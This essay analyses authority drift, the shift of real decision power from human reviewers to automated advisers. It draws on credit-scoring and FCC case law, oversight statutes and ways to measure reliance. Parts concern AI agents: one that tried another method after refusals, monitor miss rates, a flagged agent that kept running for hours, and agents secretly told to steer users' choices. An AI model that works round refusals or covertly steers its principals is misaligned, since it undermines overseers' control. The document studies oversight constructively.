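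Refusals can be ambiguous too. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about an agent that, after several refusals, stopped asking and tried another method. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limit those refusals had set. A person who refuses a command may object only to that method or to the whole aim, and a prompt with a single "no" doesn't let them specify which. In auto mode, the agent also responds to a block by looking for a safer alternative or asking the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

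Whether this amounts to authority drift depends on the customer. The healthcare company Garner Health openly delegated authority it was entitled to delegate when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The case of a developer who dismissed the notice in August without thinking is much closer to drift. But she may have had little control to lose. If she would have refused only one dangerous command in seven, as the testers did, the agent already had most of the real authority over commands, and auto mode transferred it to a stricter reviewer. For a colleague who used to read every prompt, the same default would take away control she had been using.

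Fama and Jensen's principle that one party should propose and another approve partly supports auto mode. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, a protection that a tired developer lacks. But one company makes both models, and its interests only partly match its customers'. Anthropic would suffer from a well-publicised disaster, but it also markets its agents on their ability to work for hours without interruption.

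The company faced that tension when it set the reviewer's strictness. The first stage of the review, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Most developers would probably accept that tradeoff, since they would soon turn off checks that blocked about one in twelve harmless actions. A bank might prefer more interruptions and fewer misses. Customers can add their own rules and prompts, but they start from the balance Anthropic chose.

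It can also change that balance later. By August, Anthropic had added rules about where the agent may send confidential data and a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve. It had also brought in Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the system. After the resulting changes, the share of simulated attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer had become stricter, but a developer who accepted auto mode in March after careful thought was relying by August on rules she had never considered.

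## Who is responsible, and whose decision it is in law

A developer who relies on rules she has never considered may still have to answer for what her agent does. Courts already deal with similar arrangements, such as banks refusing loans based on other companies' scores and public agencies adopting figures that private bodies prepare. Two recent judgments reached opposite results, with the European judges in effect looking for real authority and the American judges for formal authority. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score was a decision, because lenders relied on it so heavily. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers’ Research et al* (2025) that a private company's figures were only advice, because a public agency could reject them.

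### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

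OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

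Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. But a bank employee made the final choice, so the Court had to determine whether producing the score counted as a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. It then relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. Because the score played "a determining role", the Court concluded that SCHUFA had made a decision about OQ by calculating it.

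The Court also saw that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. A person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA could have replied that it had decided nothing and so owed her no explanation. The bank might have owed her one, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Two companies could then have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, notes that companies had previously assumed that a human employee at the last step kept a loan decision outside the article.

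The ruling did not abolish credit scores. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to check whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The judges had already said they seriously doubted it did. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that a company must explain to a person the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data.

Nathan Genicot objects in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score may be a decision when one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not when another treats it as one factor among several. A scorer therefore can't tell from its own work whether Article 22 applies. Yet it has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. US law already requires such agencies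 to disclose their scores and the main factors that lowered them, however clients use the scores.

A scorer could reduce the problem by requiring clients to report how they use its scores, but clients may not know either. If a bank's loan officers gradually stop looking at anything except the score, the scorer can become a decision-maker in law even though neither company has changed its contract or policy.

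The Court also did not have to decide how anyone would prove heavy reliance, because the Wiesbaden court had assumed it in its question. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score, or it may be acting on its own records of the same missed payments. Malenko and Shen likewise had to separate influence from shared opinion when they studied shareholder votes.

### When a figure is only advice

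US telecommunications companies must pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Most of them pass the cost on to their customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage they pay by dividing the fund's expected spending by the companies' expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2%. A private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the spending and adds up the revenue. The FCC publishes the percentage and then has 14 days to change it before it is "deemed approved".

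Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional on two grounds. It said that Congress had given its power to tax to the FCC, and that the FCC had passed that power to a private company.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in July 2024 by nine votes to seven. It found that before the lawsuit the FCC had never made a substantive change to the amounts the company proposed, and it saw no sign that the FCC checked them. The FCC also seemed to approve the amounts only days before each new quarter, which left little time to do anything but accept them. The court called this "a de facto abdication" and wrote that an agency must do something to show that it has used its own judgement.

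The Fifth Circuit judges were also troubled by who ran the company. FCC rules reserve nine of the 19 seats on its board for the telecommunications industry and seven for groups that receive or benefit from the subsidies, so most directors represent someone who gains when the fund grows. The court struck the scheme down because it combined reliance on the company with Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC. It did not hold that relying on the company was unlawful in itself. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) points out that two other appeals courts had rejected essentially the same challenge.

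The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the company's figures cannot take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that this requirement is enough no matter how often the FCC revises them. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules on who receives a subsidy, and the company must ask the FCC whenever those rules are unclear. The 14-day limit made no difference, because by then the FCC had reviewed the figures and published the result.

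Kagan added that a record of constant approval has several possible explanations. The FCC may not be paying attention. The company may show the FCC its projections informally and settle any disagreement before publishing them, as former commissioners told the Supreme Court. Or the rules may leave so little to estimate that there is rarely anything to dispute. The purchasing manager's unbroken record of approvals was ambiguous for much the same reasons. That ambiguity is a good reason not to infer from the approval rate that the FCC had given up its authority, but it doesn't show that the FCC was in control. The majority didn't need to find out which explanation was true, because it had decided that the power to refuse was enough.

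No justice accepted the lower court's view that the FCC's habitual approval gave power to the company, but the three dissenters left the question open because another objection settled the case for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that Congress had let the FCC set what amounted to a tax without fixing a rate or a cap, and that the percentage had grown from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37%. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating to private bodies at all.

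The dispute continues on other grounds. The dissent listed several questions that the challengers had not pressed before the justices, including whether the statute lets the FCC use a private company and whether the directors' financial stake makes the process unfair. Consumers' Research (2025) has since raised both questions with the FCC and asked it to set the percentage at zero.

### An adviser followed 99% of the time

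Suppose a city offers emergency loans and pays a private company to score the applicants. Out of 1,000 applications, the company recommends granting 900 and refusing 100. A city officer signs every decision and follows the recommendation in 990 cases. In the other ten, she refuses loans that the company recommended granting.

All 100 people with low scores were refused. If the officer drew strongly on the scores, each low score was a decision by the company under the reasoning in SCHUFA, and the company owes the applicant an explanation. Under the reasoning in Consumers' Research, the city made all 1,000 decisions, because no recommendation took effect without the officer's signature.

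In SCHUFA, it matters which way the exceptions went, and the overall figure of 99% does not show this. If the ten exceptions had been loans to people with low scores, the officer would have overturned one refusal in ten, and it would be harder to argue that a low score settles the matter. The American judges would not need to know which way the exceptions went. The results also change with the city's procedure, even if the officer and the company still agree 99% of the time.

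| How the city works | Reasoning in SCHUFA | Reasoning in Consumers' Research |
|---|---|---|
| The officer signs without opening the files | The score is a decision | The city decides |
| The officer judges each file before she sees the score | The score is probably not a decision | The city decides |
| Recommendations take effect unless she objects within 14 days, and she never looks | The score is a decision | Unclear |
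| Recommendations take effect and nobody at the city can stop them | The score is a decision | The company decides |

The third row is unclear because the Supreme Court did not have to consider an agency that only stays silent. It found that the FCC had actively approved the figures before the 14 days began. The Fifth Circuit would have objected to silence alone, since it wrote that a public body must act, and not merely acquiesce, to give private advice legal force. Something similar happens outside government, at investment funds whose ballots go out automatically unless somebody steps in.

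The two courts were answering different questions, and no real city would face both sets of rules. The European judges wanted to protect an applicant who needs an explanation from whoever can give one. The American judges had to decide whether a public body had given away public power. If they had judged this by counting rejections, agencies would have had a reason to reject a few sound proposals for show.

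A court that follows the American approach looks only for the formal right to refuse, so it will never find authority drift, which leaves that right where it was. The European approach can detect a shift in real authority, but it wouldn't distinguish a bank that had openly delegated its lending decisions from one that had drifted into relying on a score. It also doesn't relieve the bank of responsibility. The Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA had made a decision, but it didn't rule that the bank had made none, so the law can hold both to account for the same refusal.

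### What makes human involvement meaningful

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to escape it by having an employee click "approve". In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidance against this, writing that a person's oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

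Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. In the seven that call for "meaningful" human involvement, Green found three recurring requirements. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely. The purchasing manager at the pump company can refuse any order, so if she were deciding about people, she would meet the first requirement but fail the other two.

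In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that this review was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the employees knew or were qualified to judge, and none of them had spoken to the drivers. The court judged the review by what the employees had done, and their formal power to reach a different conclusion was not enough.

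Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

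Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since warning Skitka's students about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can relax this rule for policing and border control. Two people checking separately may do better than Skitka's pairs, who worked together and did no better than people working alone.

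The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the word "meaningful" from guidance into statute. It replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, which define a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Under the Act, companies may now generally make significant decisions by solely automated means, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The earlier, stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

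| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from three exceptions | Has applied since May 2018; the European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 |
| AI Act Article 14 (EU) | High-risk systems that people can oversee effectively | Became law in August 2024; due to apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
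| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Have applied since February 2026 |

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone it.

The British reform gives companies less reason to add a token reviewer, though still some. Under the EU rule, adding a person can make a forbidden decision permitted, while in the UK it mostly saves the company from having to offer the safeguards. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but are not bound by it, so it is uncertain whether a British scorer would count as making the decision.

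### Blaming the nearest person

When a decision goes wrong, people usually look for somebody to blame, regardless of who made it in practice. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that they tend to choose the human nearest to the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish wrote that the human operator of an automated system similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had limited control over it.

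One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the people who had designed the panel and given the pilots so little to do.

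A death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone, and US safety investigators named this as the probable cause. They also found that the car's software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. They found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had done too little to keep its operators attentive. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

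The operator was plainly at fault. But Uber had designed a job that meant watching a car that rarely needed help, and experiments since the 1990s had shown that people do such jobs badly. A criminal court could punish the operator for looking away, but it had no similar way of dealing with the managers who had relied on the operator to keep watching.

Authority drift can create a moral crumple zone because the person who signs off on a decision may no longer be the one who really makes it. Suppose the pump company's software chooses a foundry whose castings crack, and a customer is hurt. The purchasing manager signed the order, so an internal inquiry that adopted the reasoning in Consumers' Research would hold that she made the decision. This view has some merit, because knowing that she will have to answer for every order gives her a reason to read them. But that works only if she has the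 time and information to judge them. If the company gives her two minutes per order and a screen that shows only the winning bid, blaming her won't make the next order any safer. The people who set her workload and chose the screen could have prevented the accident more easily than she could.

Software cannot take the blame in place of a person or company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after a passenger relied on wrong information about fares from its chatbot. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. The company will therefore usually have to answer a customer's claim, but it can still decide which of its employees to blame.

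### When oversight protects the system

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when lawmakers mean them well. The argument concerns governments that use algorithms for decisions about individuals, and "oversight" means a person's judgement at the moment of each decision. It runs as follows:

1. Governments allow contested algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
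2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these rules call for.
3. Officials who believe in the oversight adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to question or reject.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

If all this is true, an oversight rule makes a faulty system look safe without making it safe.

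The first step is well documented. Of Green's 41 documents, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement. Officials also cite human oversight to defend their use of algorithms. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to predict which children are at risk of neglect or abuse, and has claimed that the tool has few, if any, unintended harmful effects because staff use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the ground that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

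Green supports the claim that people oversee algorithms badly partly with research on automation bias and partly with cases from public agencies. Police in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system trusted it too much, judging matches correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the US departed from algorithms in ways that Green considers harmful. They overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

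This evidence is too mixed to fully support the argument. Green also cites a study of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. A judge who detains more people than an algorithm recommends is not necessarily overseeing it badly. The judge may give more weight to public safety than the designers did, and the law leaves that choice to the judge. The racial disparities are stronger evidence, because they are hard to defend however cautious a court should be.

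Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several others, such as treating the people affected with dignity, slowing a process down and making someone accountable. A reviewer who rarely corrects the algorithm may still listen to a benefit claimant and explain a refusal. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which of these roles the person is meant to fill. Their reply limits Green's argument but does not refute it, because it does not help an official who has defended a tool by promising that people will correct its mistakes. And a role designed only to make someone accountable, without giving them real control, deliberately puts that person in a moral crumple zone.

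Green's examples do not prove that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad algorithms. They show officials citing human discretion to justify a tool, but an agency that needed to save money might have bought the same tool without any such rule and had nobody look at its results. Settling this would require comparing similar agencies with and without an oversight requirement. Green's best evidence is the Indiana and Wisconsin rulings, because the judges' discretion was part of the legal reasoning that allowed the scores.

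Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing why one suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that people using it decide better than they did before. The public would then review this justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it. Green does not want governments to ban algorithms or to let them decide without human reviewers. Johann Laux is more hopeful about individual overseers in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Laux accepts that they may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes rules to guard against this, such as having them decide in groups and give reasons that others can challenge.

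Both proposals add another layer of approval, which can lose its authority to intermediaries as the first did. A city council that receives a long justification drafted by the agency with the vendor's help depends on an intermediary, as the purchasing manager does, and may have less time to read. Green's demand for evidence gives the council some protection, because it can ask how many of the algorithm's errors the reviewers caught in a trial and refuse approval if the agency has never counted them.

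## How to detect that authority has moved

The override rate is the share of recommendations that the principal rejects or changes. A company can easily count refusals because the software logs every one, but counting the errors that reviewers catch is much harder. A low override rate, as in Claude Code with its 97% approval rate, can reflect good advice or a reviewer who has stopped checking.

Suppose the purchasing manager at the pump company approves 970 of the software's 1,000 recommendations in a year, and 35 of the 1,000 are bad. A manager who reviews recommendations attentively and one who approves them out of habit could both have this record.

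| | Attentive manager | Habitual manager |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations she rejects | 28 | 3 |
| Good recommendations she rejects | 2 | 27 |
| All rejections | 30 | 30 |
| Bad orders that go through | 7 | 32 |

Both managers override 3% of recommendations, but the habitual manager lets through more than four times as many bad orders as the other. She mostly turns down sound suppliers, perhaps because she remembers an old quarrel with one of them. The company can't look up how many bad orders each manager lets through, because it would have to know which 35 recommendations were bad, and then it wouldn't need a reviewer.

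### What ordinary records show

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, suggests comparing how often an operator overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This test works only over enough cases. If the software got an average of one order in 200 wrong and the manager caught 80% of its errors, she would still have a 45% chance of rejecting nothing in 200 orders.

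Tracking the override rate over time is of limited help, because better software would lower it just as inattention would. An abrupt change in the software provides a better test. If an update changes the recommended supplier on a tenth of orders and the manager still rejects 3%, she is probably not comparing the suppliers, unless the new ones are about as good as the old ones.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls empty supervision "fictional human oversight" and proposes checking the quality of overrides too. This would distinguish the two managers, because 28 of the attentive manager's 30 rejections were right, compared with only three of the habitual manager's. But a company seldom learns how a rejected foundry would have performed. It can check approvals more easily, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of them.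 If a second buyer re-examined 100 of each manager's approved orders and recognised every bad one, he would find on average about three from the habitual manager and fewer than one from the attentive manager. Even then, about one audit in 30 would find no bad orders from the habitual manager.

The time a manager spends reviewing an order limits how much she can have checked. If a competent buyer needs five minutes to compare four bids and the manager signs after eight seconds, she did not compare them. A long review proves less, since she may have left the order open during a phone call, or may leave it open deliberately once her boss starts tracking review times. It is more useful to check whether she spends longer on harder orders. A manager who compares bids should take longer when two are close than when one is clearly best.

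The time until someone acts also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Reviewing an alert quickly gives a person little control if the agent can keep acting in the meantime.

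### Recording a choice before the advice appears

If the manager has to choose a supplier before the software shows its recommendation, the company can see how many of her 970 approvals match her own first choice.

| | Attentive manager | Habitual manager |
|---|---|---|
| Her first choice matches the software's | 960 | 700 |
| It differs, and she switches to the software's | 10 | 270 |
| It differs, and she keeps her own | 30 | 30 |

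Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's choice when it differs from their own:

reliance = P(final choice = AI's choice | AI's choice ≠ first choice)

This is 10 out of 40 (25%) for the attentive manager and 270 out of 300 (90%) for the habitual one. The definition excludes orders where the manager and the software agreed from the start, because those can't show whether she relied on it.

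*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides the informative cases into four kinds, according to whether the person or the AI was right and whether the person switched. Medical researchers have measured how often a clinician who was right gives way to wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of 7% among pathologists and cite a review that found rates of 6% to 11% in several medical fields. Such rates depend on how often the advice is wrong. At the pump company, where 3.5% of recommendations are bad, the rate could never exceed 3.5%.

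When the decision is an amount, such as how many seals to stock, researchers can solve the weighted average from the pathology experiment for w, the weight of advice:

(final figure − first figure) ÷ (advice − first figure)

According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, while family doctors in one study of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI model's figure. This percentage can't be calculated when a person's first figure equals the advice. It can also fall below 0% or above 100%, and researchers who round such values to 0% or 100% may hide some of the effect.

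Asking for a first choice changes the behaviour the company wants to measure, because the manager has to open the bids before choosing. The results then show whether she defers after looking at the bids, but the habitual manager normally doesn't look at them. The company could ask about a random sample of orders, though this reveals little about how she handles the rest. The company also needs a comparison group that chooses twice without seeing the recommendation, which the pathology experiment lacked.

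### Following too often or in the wrong cases

A manager can follow the software on the right number of orders but choose the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues separate this mistake from following the software on too many or too few orders. Suppose the manager's first choice differs from the software's on 200 orders, and one of the two is right each time. The software is right on 90 of the 100 orders for routine castings and on 30 of the 100 orders involving new foundries.

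Following the software every time would give 120 right choices, while following it on castings and ignoring it on new foundries would give 160, the best possible without more information.

| How she uses the software | Right choices | Lost by following it too often | Lost by following it on the wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it on all castings and no new foundries | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it on half the orders of each kind | 100 | 0 | 60 |
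| Follows it on 90% of the orders of each kind | 116 | 32 | 12 |

In the last row, she follows the software on 180 orders. Someone who followed it that often but chose well which orders to follow it on would get 128 right, so 32 of her lost choices come from following it too often and 12 from following it on the wrong orders. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and divide each by 40, the number of extra correct choices that good judgement could add compared with always following the software.

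The manager in the second row keeps half of the disputed decisions, the same share as the ideal manager, but she would do better if she always followed the software. Reliance is therefore not a measure of accuracy, and keeping more authority does not make a person decide better.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment with questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that the AI's explanations made people rely on it too much. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from adding human judgement. The main calculation probably overstates what an ideal user could achieve, because it lets that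 user learn from the experiment's own answers, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three ways of classifying it. When a person who was wrong at first accepts correct advice, one calls this appropriate reliance, another correct AI reliance and the third beneficial over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether people decide better with AI than alone. That measure may matter most to a company, but accuracy can improve just as much when a manager has stopped deciding as when she has learned from the software.

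### Planting errors

The company can test attention more directly by planting errors, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its 1,053 testers. Suppose the company plants 50 bad suppliers during the year, and the attentive manager rejects 40 of them while the habitual manager rejects four. Allowing for chance, the attentive manager's true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%, and the habitual manager's between 2% and 19%, so 50 errors are plenty to tell them apart.

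Fewer seeded errors are enough if the result is extreme. A manager who catches none of 30 probably has a catch rate below 10%, since at 10% her chance of missing all 30 would be only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

A company that tests a manager by planting 50 errors among the recommendations she reviews should also count the good recommendations she rejects, because a manager who rejected everything would catch all 50. Adding 50 errors to the 35 real ones also more than doubles the number of bad recommendations. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so the test may make her more attentive than she is in an ordinary year.

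Airports test their security staff this way on a large scale, using a method called threat image projection. X-ray machines occasionally add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was an added picture. If it was, they examine the bag again without it. These tests measure attention rather than reliance on advice, but they show how well planted errors work in practice.

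Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. As long as the average screener found fewer than 90% of the false threats, about 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that real differences between screeners accounted for 70% of the variation in their scores. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 tests per person, depending on the six-month period. The pump company needs fewer tests because it wants to know whether its manager looks at all, rather than how people who all look compare with each other.

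The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the false threats were also more likely to find these items, but on average they found only 79% of them, a lower rate than for the false threats. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

Some false threats are too easy to spot because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners' ratings of a sample of the images identified visual flaws or unrealistic scenes in 34% of them. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), a later experiment by the same researchers, found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot, but removing that flaw would raise the share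 of false threats that screeners missed only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Familiarity with the images may matter more. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but their data cannot show how much of this came from greater skill and how much from seeing the same pictures again.

Continuous testing can also show when attention fails. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more false threats after ten minutes. But testing helps only if someone uses the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that airports had not been sending complete results to the national database, which limited their use in training.

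### The costs of testing

Planting errors means deceiving staff, and they may resent it, particularly if they can lose their job over a low score. Airports reduce the deception by telling screeners that the tests exist but not which bags contain them. The pump company could do the same, though its manager might then look for tests instead of judging the bids. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how well people detect real problems, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

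Tests can also lead people to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who reports a suspicious object, and learns that it is not a test, may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a manager who is used to absurd recommendations being tests could assume that one is sound after learning that it is not a test.

A planted error that the reviewer misses can do damage unless something else stops it. The pump company would have to hold each planted order after she signed it, and if the hold failed, it would buy castings from a bad supplier it had chosen for the test. Planting a false result in a current patient's file would be far more dangerous. A hospital could use old cases with known outcomes instead, although doctors might take less care when nobody is waiting for treatment. US clinical laboratories already have to analyse samples whose results only the testers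 know.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, covering decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model. Each company would report how many flawed proposals from AI agents its staff had overridden. They found no published test of the staff who review AI agents' work at these companies.

Where a company plants test errors affects what it learns. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, and people review about 50. Planting errors among those 50 would test the reviewers, while planting them across all the agents' work would also show how many errors never reach a person.

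### Changing only the recommendation

Most orders the manager signs involve suppliers that are at least acceptable. The recommendation effect measures how much the software influences those choices, and seeded errors don't measure this influence. The effect is the change in the probability of a decision when only the recommendation changes. Suppose suppliers A and B are both suitable for a set of orders, and the company randomly chooses which one the software recommends.

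| | Attentive manager | Habitual manager |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when the software recommends B | 50% | 5% |
| Chooses A when the software recommends A | 60% | 97% |
| Recommendation effect | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The attentive manager approved 97% of the ordinary recommendations because the software usually chose the supplier she preferred. She often rejects a supplier chosen at random because it is less likely to be the one she prefers.

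With 100 orders for each recommendation, the margin of error is about 0.14 for the attentive manager and 0.05 for the habitual one, small enough to tell them apart. A slow change is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.10 to 0.20, the company would need about 1,500 randomised orders before the change and another 1,500 after it, but this manager signs only 1,000 a year. A large organisation could combine the results of many reviewers, but it might then overlook one who had stopped checking.

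Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agents favoured each equally often, the agents' effect on the choice would be 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. Like the effect of ISS's recommendations, this figure would include people convinced by the agent's reasons.

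Randomising also means sometimes recommending a worse supplier. The company can limit the harm by randomising only between suppliers of nearly equal merit, but a manager has the least reason to disagree with the software on those orders. She might follow it whenever the choice hardly matters and still refuse every bad supplier, so if the recommendations strongly affect her choices on close orders, the company also needs to check her catch rate.

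Sometimes a cut-off allows a similar comparison without an experiment. Malenko and Shen used one to estimate an effect of 25 percentage points, which is a recommendation effect of 0.25. If the software labels suppliers "recommended" when they score at least 70, the company can compare the manager's choices just below and just above that score. The comparison fails if the payment terms also change at 70, or if suppliers can adjust their bids to score just above the cut-off.

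Both methods can miss control over the options. Software may discard eight of twelve bids before a manager chooses freely among the remaining four, and the measured effect may be only 0.10. To measure the effect of this filtering, the company would have to return some of the discarded bids at random and see how often she chooses one.

### When a change counts as drift

Authority drifts over time, so the company has to measure the recommendation effect repeatedly and compare it with the authority given to the software in company records such as job descriptions, approval rules and board minutes.

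| Recommendation effect, first year and third | What the records say | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, then 0.92 | The manager chooses throughout | Authority has drifted to the software |
| 0.10, then 0.92 | In the second year, the board let the software choose | The board delegated the decision openly |
| 0.92, then 0.92 | The manager chooses throughout | The software has had control since the first measurement |
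| 0.92, then 0.30 | The manager chooses throughout | The manager has taken back much of the decision |

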